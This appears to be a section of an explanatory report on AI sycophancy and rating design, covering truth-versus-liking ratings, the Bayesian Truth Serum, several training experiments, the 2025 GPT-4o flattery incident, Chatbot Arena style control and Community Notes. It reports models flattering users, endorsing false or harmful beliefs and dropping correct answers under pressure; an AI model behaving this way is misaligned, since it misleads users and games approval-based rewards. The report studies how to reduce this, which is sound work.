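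Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement to cheap talk, or insincere answers given when nothing is at stake. Participants could also have thought more carefully when they were paid for accuracy. They are less likely to have been guessing the researcher's view, because the payment depended on actual inflation. The pattern doesn't hold for all views of the economy. Dolan (2025) reports on a study by Matthew Graham that found partisan gaps in Americans' views of the economy after the same election may well be sincere.

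Even when the payment doesn't reward guesses about the researcher, a smaller gap has two possible explanations. People may have known the better answer and withheld it, or they may have had no ready answer and used a convenient one ("my party was in charge, so things must have improved") until money gave them a reason to think further. Prior and colleagues allow for both. In the earlier model of Colin's report, the first is leakage and the second is closer to motivated reasoning. A company that only wants better labels doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but researchers trying to find out why raters favor agreement do, and they can't learn this by comparing paid and unpaid answers.

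Malka and Adelman also doubt that paid answers are more useful. In Bullock and colleagues' data, people's unpaid answers about facts were strongly associated with how they voted, and their paid answers were much less so. Malka and Adelman take this to mean that unpaid answers better reflect the loyalties that drive behavior. Similarly, unpaid chat ratings that mix belief and liking might better predict which assistant people go back to. That is a good reason to leave the liking question unpaid, but it doesn't apply to the truth question, which is meant to find out whether the antibiotics work.

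Raters paid to match a rating company's answer key will learn to predict the key. This does no harm when the question is whether antibiotics cure colds. But whether remote work makes people more productive is contested, so a rater's reported credence would become a forecast of the company's opinion. The company could instead ask a narrower question whose answer both sides would accept, such as what a named official statistic shows, or pay only for accuracy on claims that events will settle. Either approach would exclude a large share of what people ask chatbots about.

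### Paying raters when there is no answer key

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty on questions without a known answer, the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the score for someone who gives answer k:

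score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of people who gave answer j, y_j is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share, and p_j is this person's own prediction. The first part scores the answer. The second part, summed over all possible answers, scores the prediction. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The weight α sets how much the prediction counts.

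Suppose 60 percent of raters say that a claim is false, when everyone predicted 45 percent. Answering "false" scores ln(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29, and answering "true" scores ln(0.40/0.55), or about −0.32. If α is 1, everyone also loses about 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction. Each rater who answered "false" therefore gets about 0.24 and each who answered "true" gets about −0.36, and the scores sum to zero across the group.

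Raters can expect a higher score from answering honestly than from guessing the popular answer, because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose raters know that either 80 or 40 percent of people consider the claim false, and think the two equally likely. A rater who considers it false should give the 80 percent case a chance of two in three, and so expect 67 percent of people to agree. A rater who considers it true should expect only 50 percent to say "false". The first rater will therefore think the group as a whole is likely to underestimate how many people say "false". If the group is large and everyone else is honest, this rater expects the answer "false" to score about 0.05 and the answer "true" to score about −0.28. The rater who considers the claim true also expects a higher score from answering honestly.

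The argument assumes that raters start with the same expectations about how opinions are distributed and that, given that distribution, they form their opinions independently. It also assumes that raters with different opinions make different predictions, that raters want to maximize their scores, and that the group is large enough that one rater's response hardly changes the totals. Groups in ordinary rating work are far too small, since three to five people usually judge each answer. Mytsyk and colleagues describe later versions for small groups, including one limited to questions with two possible answers.

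Honest answers also earn a rater the best score only if the other raters are honest. If every rater swapped "true" and "false" in their answers and predictions, all the scores would stay the same and every label would be wrong. Raters are unlikely to arrange that, but the example shows that the formula doesn't check answers against the facts.

For the same reason, a shared misconception can survive the method, which is designed only to reward honesty, because raters who hold the misconception are answering honestly. If all the raters believe that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and all predict that everyone will say so, each answer scores ln(1/1) = 0, and nobody has a reason to change. A misconception that most but not all raters share can even score above zero. If 80 percent of raters say yellow and the average prediction was 70 percent, the misconception scores 0.13, while the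 correct answer, given by 20 percent of raters when the average prediction was 30 percent, scores −0.41.

An informed minority sometimes does better. Suppose 70 percent of raters think the sun looks yellow from space and expect 90 percent to agree with them. The other 30 percent know that it looks white and that this surprises people, so they expect 70 percent to say yellow. The misconception now scores −0.18 and the correct answer scores 0.77. A related method, the Surprisingly Popular algorithm, chooses as the group's answer whichever one is more common than the group predicted. It depends on some raters knowing both the truth and that most people get it wrong.

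Two experiments tested the Bayesian Truth Serum on people. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names, scientific terms and other items they recognized, including some that didn't exist. People who were paid according to their Bayesian Truth Serum scores claimed to recognize fewer invented items than control groups did, even when the researchers also gave them a reason to exaggerate. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen compared many kinds of incentive for online workers doing a content analysis task. Workers were more accurate when payment came with a request to think about how others would answer, as it does under the Bayesian Truth Serum. Most other incentives had weak effects.

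The second experiment is closer to rating chat answers, but it doesn't show whether workers responded to the scoring formula or just thought more carefully because they had to imagine other people's answers. It is also easier to be honest about recognizing a brand than about a medical claim, because people know whether they have heard of something. Weaver and Prelec could catch false reports because some of the items were invented, and a rating company could do the same by asking raters whether they have heard of a made-up drug.

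The Bayesian Truth Serum can also score answers to questions of taste, because it needs only the group's answers and predictions. A quadratic rule can't pay a rater for saying honestly which of two poems they prefer, since there is no correct answer to check theirs against. A company could therefore use a quadratic rule for checkable claims and the Bayesian Truth Serum for what raters like, if it could afford enough raters per answer. Mytsyk and colleagues apply the Bayesian Truth Serum to many answers sampled from one language model, instead of answers from people, and use the score as a training reward.

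## Training experiments on whether separation reduces flattery

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a trained assistant flatters less when raters judge an answer's truth separately from how much they like it. Such a test would use prompts in which users state beliefs, some true and some false, with a pair of answers to each prompt. One group of raters would pick the answer they preferred. Another would rate how likely each answer's main claim is to be true and, separately, how much they liked the answer. The researchers would build a reward from each group's ratings, train a copy of the same assistant on each reward, and compare how often the two copies flatter.

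A good version of the experiment would include a third group of raters who answer an extra question unrelated to truth, because people who slow down to fill in a longer form may notice more errors whatever it asks. The researchers would also have to train both copies equally hard, since a mild bias in the reward can produce a lot of flattery under strong optimization.

Some existing studies come close to testing whether separating belief from approval reduces flattery. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models on errors that people had marked, but didn't measure flattery. Dandekar and colleagues changed what raters believed about the ability of the system being trained, not what they believed about the truth of a claim.

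The closest evidence on flattery comes from Sharma and colleagues, who varied the weight a reward model gave to truth while keeping the candidate answers the same. The model had been trained partly on human preferences. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) also started from a reward based partly on human preferences, and subtracted a measure of sycophancy from it. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) and the Bayesian Truth Serum experiment by Mytsyk and colleagues are less direct evidence, because AI models generated their training signals without any human ratings.

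### A reward model told to value truth

Sharma and colleagues made their truth-valuing reward model without collecting new ratings. They took the reward model behind Claude 2 and began every conversation it scored with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. They then ran best-of-N sampling with and without this exchange, each time picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful.

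The original reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than it did when asked for honesty. This suggests that it had learned something about truth that its ordinary scores underused. The request for honesty may also have lowered the scores of answers that merely sounded flattering, which would help with obvious flattery but not with falsehoods that sound neutral.

Selecting with the original model sometimes helped, though. As N increased, the chosen answers became less likely to follow a user's suggestion or repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often over the course of its reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model. The starting model and the training method evidently matter, so an improvement under best-of-N may not carry over to a trained assistant.

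Sharma and colleagues also ran a much harsher test. They told the helpful-only model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each of their 266 misconceptions. They also added an imaginary "oracle" reward model that always ranks a truthful answer above a sycophantic one. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the oracle. Across all the misconceptions, the truth-prompted reward model did somewhat better than the ordinary one, and the oracle did much better than either.

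The oracle can fail only when none of the 4,096 answers is truthful. This must have happened for about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, and better ratings could not have helped with those. For the other three-quarters, the ordinary reward model selected an untruthful answer about two times in three, even though a truthful one was available.

The test is extremely demanding, so this result is less damning than it sounds. If only one of 4,096 answers is truthful, the oracle returns it even if it is clumsy. The ordinary reward model has to score that answer above every other, and a correction that beat 99.9 percent of the agreeing answers would still lose to about four of them. In ordinary training, a correction rarely competes with thousands of flattering answers.

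The oracle is equivalent to raters who know everything and whose approval is ignored. Human credences would be much less accurate, probably most of all on the hardest misconceptions, where Sharma's crowdworkers also did worst. Both percentages are rough because Claude 2 judged which answers were truthful and which misconceptions were hardest. Still, the gap between them shows that a better truth signal could have made a big difference in this setting.

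### Subtracting flattery from the reward

Papadatos and Freedman used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity inside a model. They showed a reward model sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and trained the probe to tell them apart from the reward model's internal activity. The probe gives each answer a sycophancy score S, which they subtract from the ordinary reward R:

corrected reward = R − λ × S

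The two scores have different units, so λ converts one into the other. Papadatos and Freedman had a language model give feedback 32 times on each of a set of poems and measured how much R and S varied. They then chose λ so that the typical variation in λS was three-quarters of that in R. For example, if rewards typically vary by 1 point and sycophancy scores by 3, λ is 0.25, and an answer that scores 4 points higher on the probe loses 1 point of reward.

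They tested the corrected reward on 300 poems. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, commented on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they liked it, and once after the user said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. As best-of-N chose from more samples, up to 32, the gap in positivity between the "liked" and "disliked" comments grew with the ordinary reward and shrank with the corrected one.

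The result shows that a separate signal can make a partly human-trained reward discourage flattery instead of encouraging it. But the signal came from labeled examples of sycophancy rather than from anyone's beliefs, and the experiment used poems, which have no true verdict for a rater to believe. The experiment also used the corrected reward only to select responses, not to train an assistant. An assistant trained against that reward for a long time might learn kinds of flattery that the probe does not detect, and Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle.

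It's also unclear what the probe detects. Papadatos and Freedman offer as evidence an answer to a question about whether to keep to your values or adapt them to avoid conflict, in which words such as "authenticity" and "integrity" had the lowest sycophancy scores. A flatterer could use those words too, so the example is weak evidence. Shapira and colleagues proved that the smallest sufficient correction is an agreement penalty that applies only when the user is wrong, but the probe has no information about which users are wrong.

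### Rewards without human raters

Mohsin and colleagues split a reward into five terms and trained assistants on the total. They built 800 groups of examples, each based on a question and two passages of opposing evidence. One question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The first passage describes a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working and felt better, and the second cites estimates that a basic income would shrink the workforce and cost $3 trillion a year. The user then asserts that a basic income would reduce poverty, speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate.

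For each passage, the researchers recorded a model's answer when no user was pressing an opinion. An AI classifier then compared this reference answer with the answer given under pressure from a user. The reward has five terms. The first rises when the pressured answer doesn't contradict the reference answer, and the second rises when it supports the reference answer. The third rewards siding with the evidence, but only when the evidence goes against the user. The fourth penalizes hedging or endorsing the user's opinion, and the fifth rewards correct answers in mathematics and physics.

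To check that the terms had different effects, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with one term removed at a time.

| Term removed | Measure that worsened most | With all terms | Without this term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not contradicting the reference | Change in the answer as pressure rises (lower is better) | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| Siding with evidence against the user | Difference between answers to opposite evidence (higher is better) | 0.421 | 0.243 |
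| Penalty for hedging and endorsement | Hedging and endorsement (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.287 |
| Supporting the reference | Support for the reference (higher is better) | 0.182 | 0.093 |
| Factual correctness | Support for the reference (higher is better) | 0.182 | 0.152 |

These results are less informative than they look, because most of the measures use nearly the same formula as the term the researchers removed. The terms for factual correctness and for supporting the reference have identical formulas, so on factual questions they act as one term with a larger weight. The paper also interprets the measure in the last two rows inconsistently, treating a high score as good in the main text and as a sign of sycophancy in an appendix.

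The outside test is more persuasive. In SycophancyEval, the test set from Sharma and colleagues' study, users suggest a wrong answer to a factual question. None of the training examples took that form. Across five models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 percentage points, with Mistral's going from 80.3 to 64.1 percent and Llama 3.1's from 71.5 to 55.0. The improvement is substantial, but every model still gave in more than half the time. When users asked "are you sure?", the rate fell by at most 4 points, from a much lower starting rate. Learning to resist a show of authority also didn't make models better at challenging the way a user framed a personal problem.

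However, this test compares each model with itself before the extra training. Training on the same pressured questions with a single reward for correct answers might have worked just as well. In that case, the improvement would be due to the examples rather than the separation.

Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on true-or-false questions. They sampled 64 answers to each question, each with a prediction of how many people would say "true". The reward was the Bayesian Truth Serum score, which favors answers more common than predicted. They asked every test question with and without a user's opinion in front of it. The opinion changed the model's answer 23 percent of the time before training and 4 percent afterward. Accuracy on questions with the opinion rose from 80 to 93 percent.

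A plain reward for correct answers cut the flips to 5 percent and raised accuracy by 17 points instead of 13. Fine-tuning on examples that paired user opinions with correct answers cut the flips to 1 percent and raised accuracy by 22 points, using about an eightieth of the computation. The Bayesian Truth Serum needs no answer key, but these results give no reason to prefer it when a company has one.

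The headline figures come from a single training run and 100 test questions. On the same test, flips rose by 1 to 3 points in three of the four other models Mytsyk and colleagues tried. Flips fell by 9 points in the fourth, but the researchers picked that version of the model by hand. Their usual rule had selected a later version that never flipped, but only because it had collapsed into giving the same answer with and without the opinion. The method looked more dependable when users pushed back several times in a conversation. All five models held their position for longer on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three.

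Neither study provides much evidence about human credences, which would carry the raters' misconceptions rather than the model's. More importantly, neither reward included a score for how much anyone liked an answer, so the experiments didn't test the tradeoff between pleasing people and telling them the truth. A company that collects both credences and approval ratings has to decide how to make that tradeoff.

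### Putting truth and liking back together

Training needs a single reward for each answer, so a designer who has carefully separated truth from liking must combine them again. The simplest way is a weighted average. Let w be the weight on truth:

reward gap = w × (credence gap) + (1 − w) × (liking gap)

Colin knows antibiotics do nothing for a cold but enjoys the agreeing answer, so his credence gap is −0.9 and his liking gap is 1.0. Suppose every rater is like Colin and reports both perfectly. As before, the base model agrees with the false belief 30 percent of the time, and rewards are constant within the agreeing and correcting groups.

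| Weight on truth | Reward gap favoring agreement | Agreement after training at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.6 | −0.14 | 20% |
| 0.8 | −0.52 | 5% |

When the truth and approval ratings are weighted equally, flattery still increases slightly, even though no rater believes the false claim and raters' liking for an answer doesn't affect their truth ratings. Separate ratings make a better reward possible, but whether the assistant is trained on one depends on how the ratings are weighted.

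No fixed weight suits every question, either. A rater with a credence of 0.40 in the user's claim has a credence gap of only −0.2. If this rater likes the agreeing answer as much as Colin does, the weight on truth has to exceed 0.83 for the correction to score higher. A weight of 0.6 would reduce flattery about well-known misconceptions but increase it about obscure ones, and an average over all the questions might not show the increase.

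Credence and reward are also measured on different scales. A credence gap can't be larger than 1, but a reward model trained on preferences might score two answers 5 points apart, so equal weights would give truth very little influence. Papadatos and Freedman addressed this by matching the typical variation in their two scores. However, they measured that variation on poems, and a conversion that works for poems could be badly off for medicine.

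Mytsyk and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the weights matter. Their reward has one part for the answer and one for the accuracy of the prediction. It still reduced flips by 14 to 21 points when they doubled the weight on either part. When they dropped the prediction part, flips rose from 23 to about 47 percent and accuracy under pressure fell from 80 to 51 percent. The two parts aren't ratings of truth and liking, but the results suggest that a reward can tolerate moderate errors in its weights and still do much worse when one part is missing.

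Developers also have to choose how much weight to give truth ratings relative to approval ratings. If a company tries several weights and keeps the one whose assistant users rate most highly, it will tend to choose one that favors agreement, because people like being agreed with. Approval would then influence the truth ratings' weight, even if the ratings themselves were free of it. It is safer to choose the weight by testing each assistant on questions with known answers, including obscure ones.

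An alternative to averaging is a veto, so that no amount of liking can make up for a failure on the other score. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained models on personal advice this way. In one example, a busy researcher asks whether it's all right to let an AI write their conference reviews. The model lists other people with a stake, including the people who wrote the papers. It then simulates whether each of them, and the user, would accept each of ten possible answers. Training favors answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone rejects.

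On Reddit disputes in which other readers had faulted the user, the share of answers siding with the user fell from 75.0 to 34.1 percent. Endorsement of users' harmful plans fell from 34.4 to 3.4 percent. Training a model just to be neutral worked badly. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model responded that the user's feelings were valid, without mentioning the cheating.

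This method used no human ratings, and it separates the user's approval from other people's rather than from the truth. It is relevant mainly because it combines scores differently. A company could do something similar with credences by choosing the best-liked answer among those whose main claim raters put at 0.8 or higher. Colin's fondness for the agreeing answer would then do no harm. But the quality of the truth ratings would matter more, because a low rating from Ruth, who believes that the tablets work, would rule out the correction. On an unsettled question, perhaps no answer would pass.

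### Flattery from other sources

Some flattery would remain even if ratings were perfect and combined perfectly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied two other sources of it, the first being the rubrics that companies give to AI graders. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each of 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, they also used a rubric favoring the opposite of each quality.

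They then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric. Models trained to show a quality agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, and models trained on the opposite 36.9 percent, an average gap of 2.95 points. The gap went in the same direction for all 20 qualities and was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. This is a small effect, especially since the researchers had searched for qualities likely to produce it. For 20 qualities chosen at random, some effects went in one direction and some in the other. A rubric for liking can contain instructions about truth, so a designer who has separated the two on the rating form should also check the rubric.

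The second source is what an assistant knows about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question. Nobody retrained the models for this experiment. If raters only see conversations without profiles, they can't penalize the additional flattery, whatever questions are on the form. Adding profiles to some of the training prompts would at least let raters see it.

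The most difficult result for separate ratings comes from training on data that contain almost no flattery. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters and publicly released training data. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then disputed each answer with lines such as "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The model abandoned its correct answer 12 percent of the time before training on preference pairs and 32 percent afterward.

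No person chose between the answers in these pairs. In half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model is better at most things, but it is also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way when a user challenges it. Training on that half alone brought the rate of giving way to 35 percent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

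The pairs themselves look sound. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. When exactly one endorsed a true premise, it was preferred 87.3 percent of the time. A careful rater judging truth alone would probably have produced similar labels, so neither a separate question about truth nor a count of wins in these mixed pairs would have revealed a problem.

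Removing the worst examples didn't help either. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, using a method that had worked well against another unwanted behavior, but the model still gave in to users as often. About 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. The signal may be more concentrated in other datasets. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that 25,000 pairs selected from a different collection of 740,000 made several models more sycophantic than randomly chosen pairs did. Blank and colleagues reproduced that result with the other collection but found at most a slight effect in OLMo's large-and-tiny pairs.

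The finding has limits. Yang and colleagues, using different tests, concluded that most of the sycophancy in OLMo 3 was already there before preference training. Endorsing a false premise also differs from dropping a correct answer under pressure, so the clean mixed pairs and the increase in caving don't flatly contradict each other. In another open model, Tülu 3, whose pairs came from a varied pool of models, preference training lowered the rate slightly. Blank and colleagues suggest taking both answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. Designers should therefore consider where the answers come from as well as who rates them.

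### Whether the assistants still accept corrections

An assistant could stop flattering by never changing its mind, but then it would keep its wrong answers even when users correctly objected. Suppose an assistant is 70 percent sure of an answer and the user objects. If this user objects to 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, the chance that the answer is right drops to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.18), or 28 percent, and the assistant should change its answer. If the user objects equally often to right and wrong answers, the chance stays at 70 percent and the assistant should keep its answer.

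Most of these experiments can't tell good judgment from stubbornness.

| Experiment | Did it test users who were right? | Score of an assistant that ignored every user |
|---|---|---|
| Papadatos and Freedman | No, because poems have no correct verdict | Perfect |
| Mytsyk and colleagues | Not separately, because changes to a right answer also count as flips | Perfect on flips |
| Blank and colleagues | No, because every first answer was correct | Perfect |
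| Mohsin and colleagues | Partly, because half the evidence supports the user | Good if it followed the evidence |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Yes, by counting unfair criticism | Not comparable, because users ask for a verdict |

Sharma and colleagues' oracle wouldn't make an assistant stubborn, since it favors the truth no matter who states it. Their truth-prompted model might, but their comparisons can't show whether it would, because they don't include users who correct a mistaken assistant. Accuracy rose in Mytsyk and colleagues' experiment, so the model's new firmness was mostly justified on those questions. A model that began with more wrong answers could lose accuracy by becoming equally firm.

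Mohsin and colleagues took the most care to avoid rewarding an assistant for clinging to one position. Their reference answer changes with the evidence, so an assistant loses reward if it holds its position when the passage contradicts it. They also distinguish evidence, such as a user's explanation of how the body processes a drug, from pressure, such as "As a doctor, you should agree with me." Treating the doctor's statement as only pressure is reasonable when the assistant has a good study in front of it. But a doctor's word is some evidence about a drug, and their definition of a non-sycophantic model gives it no weight.

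The penalty for endorsing the user's opinion has a related flaw. It applies even when the passage supports the user, as it does in half the training examples. The other terms seem to have outweighed the penalty, since the trained Llama model kept its position in about 97 to 98 percent of cases where the evidence supported the user. A larger penalty might change that. None of the examples has a user correcting the assistant's mistake, so it is unknown whether these models would accept such a correction.

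On the Reddit disputes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the model trained with their method gave better verdicts overall than the untrained model, but more often blamed users whom other readers had cleared. On a second set, which told each dispute from both sides, the trained model was about as likely to blame both narrators as to excuse both, so its mistakes there didn't lean toward criticism.

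A direct trial of separate ratings could measure this with little extra work. For every question, the researchers would record whether the assistant's first answer was right and whether the user's objection was right. They would then report how often the assistant drops a correct answer and how often it keeps a wrong one after a sound correction. Mytsyk and colleagues could start with the data they already have by counting flips toward the right answer separately from flips away from it.

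## Evidence from deployed systems

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The person who wrote the prompt gives the rating, so this is author-coupled labeling on a large scale. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released a version trained with a new reward based on these ratings, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

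OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

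OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. On May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its existing signals, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". As with the weights on truth and liking, a signal that favors correction can be outweighed by one that favors agreement when its share of the total reward falls, even if neither signal changes.

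OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward and was likely to share the reward's faults. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the good results with users, and later called that decision wrong.

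The incident fits the theory that training on approval produces flattery, but it can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases, much as user profiles did in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Restoring the old version didn't identify the cause, because it reversed all the changes together.

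Three changes that can each be on or off give eight possible versions of the model. Training all eight, preferably more than once each, would show whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused trouble on their own or only in combination with the other changes. It would still be unclear whether users had rewarded answers they believed or answers they merely liked.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but this is a less convincing remedy because it helps only if the user later discovers the mistake and connects it with the advice. A user who finished leftover antibiotics for a cold on an AI's advice may be even more satisfied a week later, since colds go away within a week or two whatever the patient takes. In the experiments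 by Cheng and colleagues, people were also more willing to return to an AI that had affirmed them.

### Removing style from leaderboard votes

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. Its operators noticed that some small models ranked surprisingly high, and suspected that voters were rewarding long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 they introduced a correction called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

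The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a strength, s. Style control adds terms for how the two answers look. With length alone, the formula is

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + g × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The fraction gives a 20-token difference a large effect between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and a very small one between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the weight g from the votes. The same two models are compared many times with answers of varying length, so the regression can estimate how much better a model does when its answer is longer.

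Suppose the length coefficient g is 1, model A writes 600 tokens and model B writes 200. The difference in length divided by the total length is 400/800, so length adds 0.5 to A's log-odds of winning. If A wins 62 percent of these votes, its log-odds are about 0.49, so length accounts for all of its advantage and style control would rank the two models as equal.

The full version also counts headers, bold text and lists, though length had by far the largest effect. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first.

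This correction does not remove the effect of agreeing with the voter. If two answers about antibiotics have the same length and formatting, every style term is zero, and a vote for the answer that agrees with the voter raises the strength of the model that wrote it. The corrected strength still reflects everything that wins votes except the measured style features, so votes won by flattery are treated as votes won by substance. This matters because Chatbot Arena's voters favor agreeable answers.

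Designers could add a term for agreement, but like the agreement penalty, it would need a fact-checker to avoid penalizing models for agreeing with users who are right. The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, later added a control for sentiment. This comes closer to controlling for flattery, but an answer can endorse a false belief in a neutral tone.

Style control can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may win because it uses the extra length to explain its reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their observational analysis can't rule this out. They propose randomized trials, which could show voters the same content at different lengths.

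### How Community Notes discounts political approval

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is designed to remove a different kind of approval. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and others rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Twitter, as X was then called, began piloting the system as Birdwatch in 2021. An early version selected notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful, so a large group of like-minded raters could get its favorites displayed.

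The replacement looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as

rating = overall mean + rater effect + note effect + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater effect accounts for people who rate nearly everything helpful. The system infers a viewpoint for each rater and each note from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. In practice, the raters' viewpoints correspond closely to the political left and right. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if its note effect was at least 0.40.

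Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all the rater effects are zero, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters have viewpoints of −1 and 1. All 90 left-leaning people who rate a note call it helpful, and none of the 10 right-leaning raters do. The best fit is a note effect of 0.2 and a note viewpoint of −0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. The table compares this note with two others.

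| Note | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, overall | Note effect | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.20 | No |
| Broadly liked | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Seen only by the left | 100% | No ratings | 100% | 0.12 | No |

The 84 percent rule would have displayed the first and third notes but not the second. The third note is ambiguous because it might be excellent or just left-wing. The model resolves this ambiguity by penalizing large values. The penalty is five times as large for note effects as for viewpoints, so the model attributes most of the approval to politics until someone on the right has rated the note.

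This removes one reason for liking a note, but what remains is still approval, because the system never asks for a credence.

### Why the other side's approval is informative

Approval from people a note disappoints is better evidence that the note is accurate than approval from people it pleases. Suppose left-leaning raters call notes that embarrass a right-wing politician helpful 80 percent of the time, whether or not the notes are accurate, while right-leaning raters call 60 percent of the accurate ones and 20 percent of the inaccurate ones helpful. If such a note has a 50 percent chance of being accurate, approval from a left-leaning rater leaves that probability unchanged, while approval from a right-leaning rater raises it to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent.

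Approval from a second right-leaning rater would raise it to 90 percent, but only if the two raters judged independently. If both relied on the same newspaper article, the second approval would add little.

The argument fails for mistakes that both sides share. Suppose a note wrongly "corrects" a post that said the sun looks white from space. Suppose also that raters of every political view approve of 80 percent of notes that repeat a popular misconception but only 60 percent of notes that contradict one. One approval from each side then lowers the chance that the note is accurate from 50 to 36 percent. If 80 percent of raters on each side approved of the note, its note effect would be 0.50, the same as for the broadly liked note in the table.

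A note effect is therefore evidence about whether a note is accurate, and the strength of that evidence depends on the topic and the raters. Like the Bayesian Truth Serum, the formula compares raters only with one another, not with the facts, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean the note has a 50 percent chance, or any other particular chance, of being accurate. Someone would have to check a sample of notes independently to find out how well the scores predict accuracy.

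### Checks on the notes

Researchers led by the University of California San Diego checked the accuracy of crowdsourced notes on X about Covid-19 vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist assessed a random sample of 205 notes from the first year after the system's wider launch in December 2022. They judged 97 percent accurate, 2 percent partly accurate and 0.5 percent inaccurate. About half cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7 percent relied on poor ones, such as blogs.

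The accuracy of the vaccine notes is a very good result on a politically divisive topic. It doesn't show how much the formula contributed, because volunteers who look up sources might write mostly accurate notes anyway. To find out, reviewers would have to check rejected notes on the same subject. Vaccines also have a large scientific literature for writers to cite, which many disputed subjects lack.

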